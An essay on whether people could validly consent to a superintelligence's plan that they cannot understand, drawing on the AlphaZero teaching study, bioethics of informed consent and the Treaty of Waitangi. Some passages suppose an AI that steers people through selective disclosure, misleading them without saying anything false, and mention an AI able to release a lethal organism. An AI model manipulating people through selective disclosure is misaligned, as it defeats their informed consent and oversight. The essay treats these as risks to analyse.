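Suppose an arrangement draws on twelve unfamiliar subjects, each of which takes a gifted student ten years to learn. One person would need 120 years to learn them all. Twelve people could learn one subject each in ten years, but none of them would know how the subjects affect one another, and there are 66 pairs to consider. The group might work these out through discussion, as engineers and doctors do on a hospital project. But ten years would be too long if the arrangement were meant to stop an epidemic this winter.

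The designer may also keep changing its work. If a typical year's revisions would take a person two years to study, she falls another year behind every year. Dividing the studying among more people would help for a while. People could also ask the designer to slow down, which might be the most useful request, since a delay would give them time to learn some things they otherwise couldn't.

A superintelligence might be a very good teacher, and good teaching would shorten the delay, though nobody knows by how much. A subject that takes ten years to learn from books might take two with a perfect tutor, but it seems very unlikely to take an afternoon.

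### What a shared language adds

Katja Grace (2023), who writes about the future of AI, disputes the common claim that a powerful AI would not trade with humans because humans do not trade with ants. She argues that humans don't hire ants because they can't tell them what the job is or that they would be paid, whereas an AI could tell people both. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, she says, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. She estimates that feeding a colony of a million would take about three dollars' worth of sugar a day, and guesses that such a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for around five dollars a day.

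Grace anticipates the objection that an AI's concepts would be as far beyond people as human concepts are beyond ants. She answers that a useful bargain needs very few concepts. If people could tell ants that leaving the house now would earn them a plate of honey, both sides would gain. She also suspects that ants lack the memory and stable identity needed to keep a commitment for five minutes, while humans plainly have both.

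This is convincing about simple exchanges, so humans could consent to some of what a superintelligence might propose. An ant that understood "leave the house and get honey" would understand everything that mattered to it in the deal. But a shared language would not make the anteater farms acceptable, because the ants would agree to the part they understood and get the rest as well. Conitzer's ants heard about food and predators, but that did not save them from the fungus.

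Conitzer considers whether language, culture and some help from AI might let human understanding extend indefinitely. He finds this plausible up to a point and thinks people still have a great deal to learn. But humans would avoid the ants' position entirely only if they could learn everything significant, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of that. His view is largely compatible with Grace's, because she is discussing whether the two sides could trade, while he is discussing whether the weaker side could direct the stronger one. Consenting to a lasting arrangement requires more shared concepts than a single trade does, but perhaps fewer than directing the stronger side, since a person can accept a plan she could never have drawn up.

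### Conitzer's other pictures of advanced AI

Conitzer describes five other kinds of AI that alignment researchers might be thinking of. He explicitly says that humans could usefully take part in decisions if the AI is not much cleverer than they are. The other answers in the last column are inferences from his descriptions.

| Conitzer's picture | The AI | Could humans weigh in? |
|---|---|---|
| Not much further to go | Ahead of people in everything, but at a level that a talented person could almost reach in one subject after a lifetime of study | Yes, with much effort and help |
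| Special abilities | Far ahead in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and possibly behind in others | Yes, if it has to wait for them |
| Shallow imitation | Very good at imitating people, with little real understanding | Yes, though its own account of a plan may be confused |
| AI that can build more powerful AI | Not superintelligent, but able to make something that is | On whether to build the successor, more than on what the successor does |
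| Lack of access to what it is like to be human | Vastly superior in intellect, but without the experience of being human | On how life under an arrangement feels, but perhaps not on how it works |

Much depends on how likely an AI is to stop just above human level. One reason to expect this would be that humans are already near a peak in the range of possible minds, which Conitzer finds implausible. Humans appeared so recently that evolution has had little time to improve on the first species able to build a civilisation.

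He thinks an AI with special abilities is more realistic. Such an AI might be able to rapidly release an organism that kills everyone, yet be unable to develop a new scientific theory. People could fully understand this plan if they heard about it beforehand, but they would lack time and the power to refuse, and teaching would not give them either.

Conitzer points out that an AI that could build a superintelligence would probably know as little as people do about how things look to its successor. It might give excellent engineering advice and still be unable to tell people what they were agreeing to.

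An AI without human experience would lack some knowledge that people have. Conitzer compares it to the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of a scientist who knows everything about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She doesn't know what it is like to see red, which even a child outside the room knows. The AI would have a reason to consult people, because it would need what they know. But they might still be unable to give a useful answer about an unfamiliar way of living, just as ants could not report in advance how they would feel about travelling on a fast spaceship.

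### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed a practical test of whether a machine's knowledge can be passed on to people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three grades of machine learning. A weak learner gets better at prediction. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people well enough that they perform measurably better than they could have without it. This test requires people to use what they were taught, so saying that they follow an explanation is not enough.

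Chess is a convenient test because machines are clearly better at it than people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

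They first had to find the concepts. Before moving, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, preferring some and rejecting others. At each position along a continuation, its network's activity can be written as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for another list of numbers, v, that scores the preferred continuation (z⁺) at least as high as a rejected one (z⁻) at every step t. In outline, the problem is:

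minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the entries in v. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so v is more likely to capture one idea than a mixture of several. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

Most of the candidates were useless for teaching people anything new, because some were already familiar and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the finished program in the relevant positions, trained it on examples of each concept, and tested it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then kept only the concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remainder,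 leaving less than 2 percent of the original candidates.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved puzzles that called for the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

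| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, White attacks with a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near Black's king, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. This seems to waste a move, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which later lets White give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that chess players learn to avoid. Without the pawn's advance, White would be lost. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterward, and called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural".

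All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and with those rises and falls an ordinary standard error across the thirteen concepts would be at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice that, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck alone.

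The reason for the improvement is less certain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players, or that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged them to look for strange moves. They think top players are less susceptible to this encouragement because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. In the trial with the earlier version of AlphaZero, the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, a comparison that could separate the two explanations. They describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. Showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have made the result much easier to interpret.

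In the 2023 preprint of the study, Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That goes further than the results, because the test covered a small selection of concepts that a weaker program had already learned, and the pupils were among the best chess players alive. Even after the lessons, the players missed more than half of the new puzzles. In a later summary, the researchers more modestly called the study a "proof of concept" and placed the concepts "at the frontier of human understanding".

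Still, the study is evidence that humans can learn at least some of what a machine discovers at a superhuman level. A failure would have been harder to interpret. If the grandmasters had not improved, they might have needed another month or better lessons, or there might have been nothing to learn. Likewise, if people failed to learn something from a superintelligence, that would not show that it was beyond them.

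Chess also gives the grandmasters advantages that people would lack in trying to understand an arrangement for a whole society. Humans invented the game, both sides know its rules and what counts as winning, and AlphaZero had already shown that its moves work. Even so, the grandmasters could learn to find a move without being able to state the idea behind it, and Schut and colleagues had trouble putting the concepts into words. Similarly, a person who can only pick out the AI's preferred policy from a list has learned to predict the AI without necessarily knowing what the policy would do to her.

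No larger trial with grandmasters seems to have followed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points to Go, where research published in 2023 found that human players improved after superhuman programs arrived, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. It also reports that newer models can explain their moves in English, which AlphaZero never did for the grandmasters. This should make lessons easier to follow, although a fluent explanation is useful only if it gives the real reason for the move.

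### Concepts that humans may lack

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined how well the concepts inside a grandmaster-level chess model match human ones. The model's early layers encode ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy. In deeper layers, closer to the choice of a move, accuracy falls to between 50 and 65 percent, which Lomasov and colleagues describe as a drift towards "alien representations". This fall does not establish whether the deeper layers hold something people could not learn, since they might contain ordinary ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

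Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, make the stronger claim that a language model may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They contrast this with an AI that has ideas people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice seems to be of this second kind.

Part of their case is mathematical. A property of a model's internal states can be treated as the set of states that have it. If there are infinitely many possible states, there are uncountably many such sets, so no list could contain them all. The descriptions people can write are finite strings of symbols, which can be listed. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, and most properties have no description.

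The argument is valid, but it applies just as well to a cup of tea, if the tea's temperature can take any value in a range. Almost all of the resulting properties are arbitrary collections of states that no mind would have a use for. A model running on a real computer has a finite number of states, because the computer stores each number to a limited precision. Every property of those states therefore has a finite description, if only a list of the states. The list might be far too long for anyone to read, but the argument doesn't prove that any property of a real machine is impossible to describe. Pierucci and colleagues accept that it is an empirical question whether trained models actually use distinctions beyond human concepts.

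Researchers might be able to investigate whether a model has a concept humans lack without first working out what the concept means. They could find a pattern in the model's activity, measure when it occurs and see how the model behaves when they strengthen or remove it. One existing method translates internal activity into English, then tries to reconstruct the activity from the English alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information survived the translation. A poor reconstruction could mean that the model has a concept humans lack, but it could also mean that the translation was bad, so researchers would want to see several methods fail before drawing any conclusion. Even if those methods failed, people might be able to switch the pattern off and observe what changed, which would give them some control over a part of the AI that they did not understand.

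## Deciding how much a party must understand for its consent to count

A person who had learned some of what a superintelligence knows might still understand only part of an arrangement it designed. Whether her consent would count depends on how much understanding consent requires, and philosophers disagree widely about that. Most of them had patients and research volunteers in mind, so their standards need some adjustment to apply to a party who cannot follow a plan at all.

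### Consent as authorisation

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their history and theory of informed consent, set a demanding standard. For them, a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. They reject the usual definition, that a competent person consents when she receives a thorough disclosure, comprehends it and voluntarily agrees. Courts care about disclosure because it helps them decide who is liable, but a surgeon who needs her own appendix out can give informed consent without being told anything.

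They distinguish authorising a treatment from going along with it. A patient may accept a treatment plan because the doctor ordered it, much as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal. This patient assents without using any authority of his own. A patient who authorises a treatment gives someone else the right to carry it out and takes on some of the responsibility for the result, and she has to understand that she is doing both.

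Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish authorisation from consent that satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol gives a kidney to her injured twin. She has expected this decision for years and discusses it in detail with the transplant team, but her state sets the age of consent for surgery at twenty-one, so her authorisation has no legal effect. Conversely, a patient can sign a form she has not understood, and the hospital files it as consent. People could likewise sign everything the law required for an AI's arrangement without authorising it.

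On this account, someone who cannot follow a plan cannot authorise it. She might be able to authorise the designer to decide for her, since Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could, in unusual cases, authorise a doctor to make all the decisions about her treatment. But that patient knows roughly what doctors do. Someone who gave a superintelligence the same permission probably would not substantially understand even the decision to delegate.

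### The four abilities

Doctors need a practical way to tell whether a patient is able to decide. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (Appelbaum and Grisso, 1988) lists four skills included in legal standards of competence: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, and reasoning about the options. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) gives doctors questions to ask about each skill.

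He describes a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous ulcer on her foot. Her surgeon recommends amputation below the knee, and she refuses because she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor thinks she has become more confused over the past year and may be depressed.

To show that she understands, she has to explain in her own words what is wrong with her, what the surgeon proposes, and the risks and benefits of the operation, of any alternative and of doing nothing. Appreciation means accepting that these facts apply to her. A woman who could recite the dangers of gangrene but insisted that her own foot was healthy would lack it. To show that she can reason, she has to compare the options and give reasons for her preference, though they need not persuade the doctor, because patients are allowed to make unreasonable choices. Finally, she has to express a choice,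 without words if necessary, and not keep reversing it because of her illness.

Appelbaum would count her as competent if she can do all this. But because she will probably die without the operation, he thinks her doctor should expect her to do it relatively well. Some commentators object to raising the standard as the stakes rise. If Appelbaum is right, an arrangement that nobody could later undo would call for a very strict test.

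Doctors are poor at judging competence without clear criteria. In one study that Appelbaum cites, five physicians who watched videotaped assessments agreed about as often as chance would predict, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving physicians specific legal standards raised the score to 0.46. In another study, as many as 48 percent of 302 medical inpatients were not competent to consent to treatment, and their clinical teams had noticed only about a quarter of those patients.

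Whether someone has these abilities depends on the decision. Someone who could easily decide about an amputation might be unable to decide about a plan that relies on concepts she cannot form. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, a study of court judgments, treats the inability to grasp relevant concepts as a plausible reason for finding that a person does not understand a decision.

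Appelbaum's advice is harder to apply if nobody can understand the plan. He thinks doctors should find a patient incompetent only if she performs at the very bottom of the range, because a democracy presumes that the vast majority of people can make their own decisions. A judge who kept that presumption would have to call nearly everyone competent to accept something that no one understood. Appelbaum recommends treating whatever is impairing the patient's thinking, teaching her more carefully or bringing in an adviser she trusts, and looking for a substitute decision maker if these fail. These remedies would not help much either, because no human adviser or substitute would understand the plan any better than she did.

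### Consent as giving up particular claims

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, take a narrower view of consent. They think its main purpose is to permit a limited action that would otherwise violate someone, such as an operation on her body, rather than to exercise autonomy. A patient who consents to an operation gives up her claim that this surgeon not cut her here, and keeps her other claims. Someone facing a plan she could not understand would therefore have to know which of her claims it affected, but could remain ignorant of much else.

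Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, work out a similar view in more detail. They think a person has to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. The last of these is hard to pin down because any act has countless true descriptions. A doctor who takes blood is "doing something to someone's body" and also moving a steel tube at a certain speed in a certain direction.

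Millum and Bromwich answer that the two parties need a shared understanding of how their rights and duties towards each other will change. A patient has to know that the doctor will put a needle into his arm and remove some blood. If he thinks she is an amateur artist who wants to draw a picture of his blood, his "yes" doesn't permit her to use the needle.

In a harder case, a doctor asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle for a muscle biopsy. She means a large type called a gun needle, but he agrees while imagining a small one. If he took her to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the large one, even if he didn't know such needles existed. If he took her to mean an ordinary hypodermic needle, the communication has failed and he has consented to nothing. So a person can consent to something without having the exact concept of it, as long as both parties have in mind a broader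 concept that covers it.

This would make it much easier to consent to a superintelligence's plan. Suppose a woman cannot follow an AI's plan for her region's water supply, but understands that the AI would dig up her garden and record how much water she uses. She could give up her claims against those two things without knowing how the plan worked. She would have trouble only if the plan also affected her in some way she had no concept for.

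Conitzer's ants would have trouble understanding an anteater farm because they have no concept of one. On Millum and Bromwich's analysis, they could permit the spearing at most.

### Risks the designer knows about and cannot explain

*Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, a 2018 paper by Bromwich and Millum, says the purpose of disclosure is to stop the person asking for consent from controlling the decision. It questions the assumption that researchers must disclose information because volunteers must understand it. For example, a doctor tells Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, about the risks of an experimental injection. She goes through the form with him and gives him time to ask questions. A week later it turns out he thought the injection was safe because she was a doctor. Bromwich and Millum's account implies that his consent can still be valid, since she gave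 him the information and he failed to use it.

Miguel's consent would be invalid if the doctor had known about another risk and kept quiet, because she would have been controlling his decision. It would be valid if nobody had known about the risk, because she could not have used it to influence him. It would also be valid if she failed to mention that the lead researcher has a bushy beard, even if beards terrify Miguel and he would have refused had he known, because she had no reason to expect this to matter to him.

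None of these cases quite fits a designer that knows about a risk but cannot explain it. Such a designer would not be hiding the risk, because it would explain it if people had the concepts. But it alone would know about the risk when it chose which plan to offer, so it could steer people much as a doctor with a secret could. Millum and Bromwich say that a doctor should disclose information in a way that lets the patient use it. The designer could at least warn people that the plan carried a risk it could not explain, and describe how bad the result might be in familiar terms, such as deaths or lost income. Being unable to explain the risk fully would be a poor excuse for not giving this warning.

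A person can validly consent to a bad deal. Millum and Bromwich accept that to protect their own interests or decide well, people usually need to understand more than the minimum for valid consent. The woman with the garden could give valid permission for a plan she would have rejected if she had understood it.

### How much trial participants understand

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of how well people understand the clinical trials they join, covering 135 groups of participants.

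| What participants had to understand | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The study would keep their information confidential | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
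| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| The treatment might not help them | 62.4% |
| At least one risk, which they had to name | 54.9% |
| Placebo (some people receive a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

Results varied widely between the studies behind these averages, and the figure for randomisation could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 63 percent. Participants did worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words. Some researchers questioned people years after they had consented, so part of what looks like poor understanding may be forgetting. Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over thirty years.

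Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested participants' knowledge with questionnaires. The share who understood randomisation ranged from 10 percent in an Argentine study to 96 percent in one group in an American study. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85 percent of urban participants and 21 percent of rural ones knew that taking part was voluntary. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect understanding to be no better in ordinary medical care, because doctors probably explain trials more thoroughly than routine treatment. Understanding can be worse in research outside hospitals. Only 26.3 percent of people in a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia knew that it was research, according to *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*.

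People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In the Argentine study, 51.4 percent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 percent scored high on the questionnaire. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, asked 334 healthy Americans to imagine joining a trial of a stroke-prevention drug. Each person read one of three forms and then answered 14 questions without looking back. Readers of the original 21-page form got 65.7 percent right, compared with 79.3 percent for a 14-page version in simpler language and 69.3 percent for a three-page version. Yet 95.2 percent of all participants felt well informed or very well informed, with no significant difference between the forms.

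A party may know the facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants answered about 90 percent of the factual questions correctly, whether they had received the information by video or in writing. Only about 35 percent correctly answered the one question that required an inference. A single question is weak evidence, but someone judging an arrangement would need to make many such inferences.

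The standard view requires people to understand everything the researcher has a duty to disclose. Millum and Bromwich (2021) note in *Informed Consent* that, under this view, participants with poor understanding did not give valid consent. Their own account would count many of these consents as valid, but not all. A quarter of the participants in Tam and colleagues' analysis did not understand that taking part was voluntary. Someone who thinks she has to say yes does not know how to refuse, so she does not meet even the minimal standard.

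Most of the misunderstandings in these studies concern ideas that people can learn. Anyone who has seen a coin toss can understand randomisation, and the simpler consent form in the stroke study raised scores by nearly 14 percentage points. The studies show how badly explanations often fail, but they don't show what happens when the listener has no way to form the concept.

### The comparison with surgery and software

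People less worried about an incomprehensible plan can point out that humans already consent to many things they don't understand. Few patients could explain how a general anaesthetic works, and almost nobody reads software terms before agreeing to them. If their consent counts, perhaps consent to a superintelligence's plan would too.

The anaesthetic shows that people can consent to something without knowing how it works, but the patient knows that she will be unconscious while a surgeon cuts her, that she will very probably wake up, and that a few people do not. She had these concepts before she met the surgeon, and she can ask the many people who have had the same operation. A new drug designed by a superintelligence might be similar, if doctors had tested its effects and only its chemistry was a mystery. The comparison fails for a plan whose effects people cannot describe either.

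A patient also depends on other people who understand the operation. Her surgeon's colleagues could object to a bad plan, and expert witnesses could explain it to a court if it went wrong. No human could object to or explain a plan in this way if all humans found it incomprehensible. An arrangement also lasts, whereas an operation is over within a day and the patient can refuse the next one.

Software is a weaker precedent, because clicking "agree" on unread terms is barely consent. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the click may be legally effective even if the user has authorised nothing. This usually does users little harm, because they can delete the program and courts can refuse to enforce an outrageous clause. Consent this careless would be a strange standard for an arrangement that people might never be able to leave.

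### Consent to an experience that nobody can describe beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul asks how people can rationally choose an experience they cannot imagine. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but that you could not understand it until you became one. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people have to go through it to know what it is like, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about. Having a first child is often transformative in both ways.

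In the usual theory of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire might know all the probabilities and still have no values to multiply them by. Her tastes would also change if she became one, so it is unclear whether she should rely on her current ones. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to find out what the new life is like.

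Millum and Bromwich describe a case of this sort. Ezra has never had sex, and when his partner asks whether he is sure, he says yes. He doesn't know how it will feel, but he knows how and where their bodies will touch, so Millum and Bromwich think his consent is valid. This is compatible with Paul's view, because Ezra could give valid permission even if he had no rational basis for his choice.

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, considers psychiatric patients offered psychedelic therapy. They cannot anticipate the experience, and it may alter their values, so it is unclear how they could tell whether the treatment suits them. Villiger argues that many of them still know enough to consent, because they know that they want to change their present condition and that the therapy is an effective way to do it.

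People in the middle of a famine might reason similarly about a superintelligence's plan to end it. But a psychiatric patient can learn that a drug works from trials that followed earlier patients who took it. There would be no such trials of a new arrangement for a whole society. If the arrangement changed what people cared about, their later approval would also be weak evidence, because the change itself might have produced it, as with the vampires' enthusiasm.

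Ezra and the psychedelic patients at least find out what they agreed to, but people under an incomprehensible arrangement might understand it no better after fifty years than on the day they accepted it.

### Assent and refusal in children

Children regularly live under decisions they only partly understand. Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, discuss their earlier study, which scored the four abilities in 161 young patients with a structured interview. Children aged 11.2 and over were generally competent to decide about joining research, and those aged 9.6 and under were not. Hein and colleagues recommend that both the child and the parents consent once the child is 12, and that professionals assess children between 10 and 12 individually.

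The study did not find the expected link between the risk or complexity of a decision and whether a child counted as competent. It suggests that a child with the necessary abilities may be able to make a serious decision as well as a minor one, if the information is good. That is encouraging for people facing a complicated plan, but only if someone can explain the plan in terms they understand.

Hein and colleagues also cite a finding that doctors and researchers tend to judge a child competent when the child's decision matches their own idea of what is best. A designer judging whether people understood its plan might make the same mistake and take their agreement as a sign of understanding. This would be a good reason to have someone else judge.

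*Helping Them Decide*, a review of ways to explain research to minors, describes how, for younger children, a parent or guardian consents and the child assents where feasible. A parent may sometimes override a child's refusal, for example by holding an eight-year-old still for an urgent injection.

A person needs less understanding to refuse than to consent. Faden and Beauchamp set the same conditions for informed refusal as for informed consent, apart from the authorisation itself, but a refusal doesn't have to be informed to withhold permission. If a woman rejects a superintelligence's plan because she can't understand it, she may be turning down something excellent, but the superintelligence still doesn't have her consent and would need some other justification for going ahead.

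### What animals can agree to

Kantin and Wendler (2015), in *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?*, give two reasons for taking an animal's refusal seriously. First, an animal that struggles is often frightened or in pain, so researchers have some reason to consider the dissent of any animal they use. Second, some animals can direct their own lives to a degree that deserves respect in itself. Kantin and Wendler think this applies to chimpanzees at least, and that researchers should seek such animals' assent when possible.

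In *Interspecies Justice*, Healey and Pepper (2021) argue that animals sometimes have a right to self-determination but cannot exercise it by giving or withholding consent. They add that animals can often assent or dissent, and that this affects when people may touch, hold or bathe them. A dog assents to brushing when it leans into the brush but not when it keeps walking away.

Humans who could not understand a superintelligence's plan would have at least as strong a claim to have their refusals respected. But assent covers only what the party is aware of. A dog that assents to being brushed cannot also assent to the breeding that gave it a coat that needs brushing.

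### The supposed bargain with domestic animals

Some writers nevertheless describe domestication as a kind of agreement. The science writer Stephen Budiansky argues in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992) that domestication happened partly because some wild animals did better near human settlements, where they found food and protection, and not simply because humans captured them and forced them into service. The animals that tolerated people left more offspring, and their descendants now vastly outnumber their wild relatives. On this view, domestic animals in effect struck a bargain with humans, who feed and protect them and take work, milk and meat in return.

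The philosopher Clare Palmer compares this supposed bargain with social contract theory in *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract* (1997). In most versions of that theory, free people who understand what they are doing agree to live under an authority. Palmer doubts that animals could have given free consent of this kind. They also cannot withdraw, and domestication has brought them losses as well as benefits. She objects that calling the relationship a contract can make it seem legitimate, even though humans hold nearly all the power.

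Palmer would have a good objection even if Budiansky is right about the history. Natural selection can favour whatever leaves more descendants without any animal choosing anything. A large population may also live badly. Chickens are extremely numerous, but a hen in a crowded cage doesn't benefit from their numbers. And the wolves that first scavenged around human camps could not have foreseen that some of their descendants would be pugs.

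Humans could come to depend on a superintelligence in a similar way, accepting one convenient service after another until they could no longer manage without it. A larger and more comfortable population would be some evidence that the arrangement was good for people, but not that they had consented to it. Unlike the wolves, humans could notice what was happening and discuss it. This makes it more plausible to treat their staying as tacit consent, but only if they could still leave.

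### Five parties and the four abilities

The table's entries for the child and the trial participant draw on work by Hein and colleagues and by Tam and colleagues. No one has run the test on the other parties, so their entries are judgments based on what each could plausibly do.

| Party | Understand | Appreciate | Reason | Express a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ant beside an anteater farm | No, it has no concept of a farm | No | No, it cannot compare life with and without the farm | Barely, by staying or moving away |
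| A dog at the vet | Not what the injection is for | It knows that the needle hurts, but not that it will get better | It may put up with the vet for a treat, but it cannot weigh the needle against the illness | Yes, about what is happening now |
| A child of eight | Partly, in simple words | Partly, and less well for distant consequences | Partly | Yes |
| A trial participant | Usually, though between 24 and 48 percent miss any given item | Often, though more than a third may not see that the treatment might fail | Usually | Yes, though about a quarter do not know that they can withdraw |
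| A person offered a superintelligence's plan | Only the parts for which she has concepts | Only the effects that resemble something she knows | Yes, but only about options that she can describe | Yes |

All five can express a preference, so a "yes" on its own reveals very little. The person offered the plan can probably reason better than most of the others, but she doesn't understand enough of the plan to reason about all of it. If a doctor asked her to explain it in her own words, she could explain only part of it. A careful assessor would record that she was not competent to decide on the plan as a whole, however intelligent she was.

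Unlike the ant, the dog and probably the child, she could notice the gap herself. She could say which parts she could explain and refuse to sign for the rest. The designer might then offer the parts separately, but that would help only if each part worked without the others. The farms would have failed this condition, because the ants could understand the spearing the humans wanted but not the breeding the humans also needed.

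## Checking an explanation that comes from the more capable party

People will probably have to learn about a superintelligence's plan from the superintelligence itself, which may gain from their agreement. It could mislead them without saying anything false. Suppose a quarry company asks a village to approve a new road. Its spokeswoman truthfully tells the villagers that the road will halve the drive to the hospital, that nobody will lose a house, and that the next village approved a similar road by a large majority. She doesn't mention that 900 lorries a day will use the new road.

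The villagers could still ask who else would be driving on the road, because they know what lorries are, but people cannot ask about a hidden harm they have no concept of. A full account of a large plan might take years to read, so even an honest designer has to choose what to mention, and that choice may determine what people decide.

### The two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

In 1839 the British government sent Captain William Hobson to acquire sovereignty over New Zealand, with instructions to obtain the "free and intelligent consent" of the Māori. Hobson and his assistants drafted a treaty in English. Hobson spoke no Māori, so the missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward translated it overnight. On 5 February 1840, at Waitangi, Hobson read out the English text and Williams the Māori one, and the chiefs debated it for hours. More than forty signed the next day. By September more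 than 500 chiefs around the country had signed, all but 39 of them on the Māori text.

| Article | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| First | The chiefs give the Queen all their rights and powers of sovereignty | The chiefs give the Queen *kawanatanga*, or governorship |
| Second | They keep possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property, and the Crown gets the exclusive first right to buy any land they sell | They keep *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and treasures, and agree to *hokonga* (buying and selling) of land with the Queen's agent |
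| Third | Māori receive the Queen's protection and the rights of British subjects | Roughly the same |

*Kawanatanga* comes from *kawana*, the missionaries' version of "governor". The chiefs had heard of the governor in Sydney, and of Pontius Pilate, who is a *kawana* in the Māori New Testament. A chief could reasonably think he was keeping his own authority and accepting an official who would control unruly British settlers. Historians have pointed out that the 1835 Māori declaration of independence used a stronger word, *mana*, for sovereign authority, and that few chiefs would have signed away their *mana*.

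The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, examined these events in a 2014 report. It found that the British had entered the negotiations intending to gain the power to make and enforce law over Māori as well as settlers, but had not explained this to the chiefs and had talked instead about protecting Māori and controlling British subjects. The Tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 did not cede sovereignty but agreed to share power with a governor who would be their equal and have a different role. It did not decide how the Crown later came to hold sovereignty. The Attorney-General, Christopher Finlayson, responded that there was no question that the Crown held it.

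By his own account, William Colenso, the mission's printer, interrupted the signing to ask Hobson whether he thought the chiefs understood the treaty. Hobson replied that he had done all he could and that they had heard Williams read it. James Busby, who had helped draft the treaty, added that Hone Heke, the chief about to sign, had said the day before that Māori must trust their missionaries in such matters.

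The two sides at Waitangi were equally capable, and the misunderstanding arose from language and from what the chiefs weren't told. Someone could have cleared it up by telling them that the governor's judges would be able to hang a chief. Nobody did, and a public reading, hours of debate and 500 signatures failed to reveal the misunderstanding. Readings, debate and signatures would be even weaker evidence of understanding if one side could not have understood the treaty in any language.

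### Holding the stronger side to what the weaker side understood

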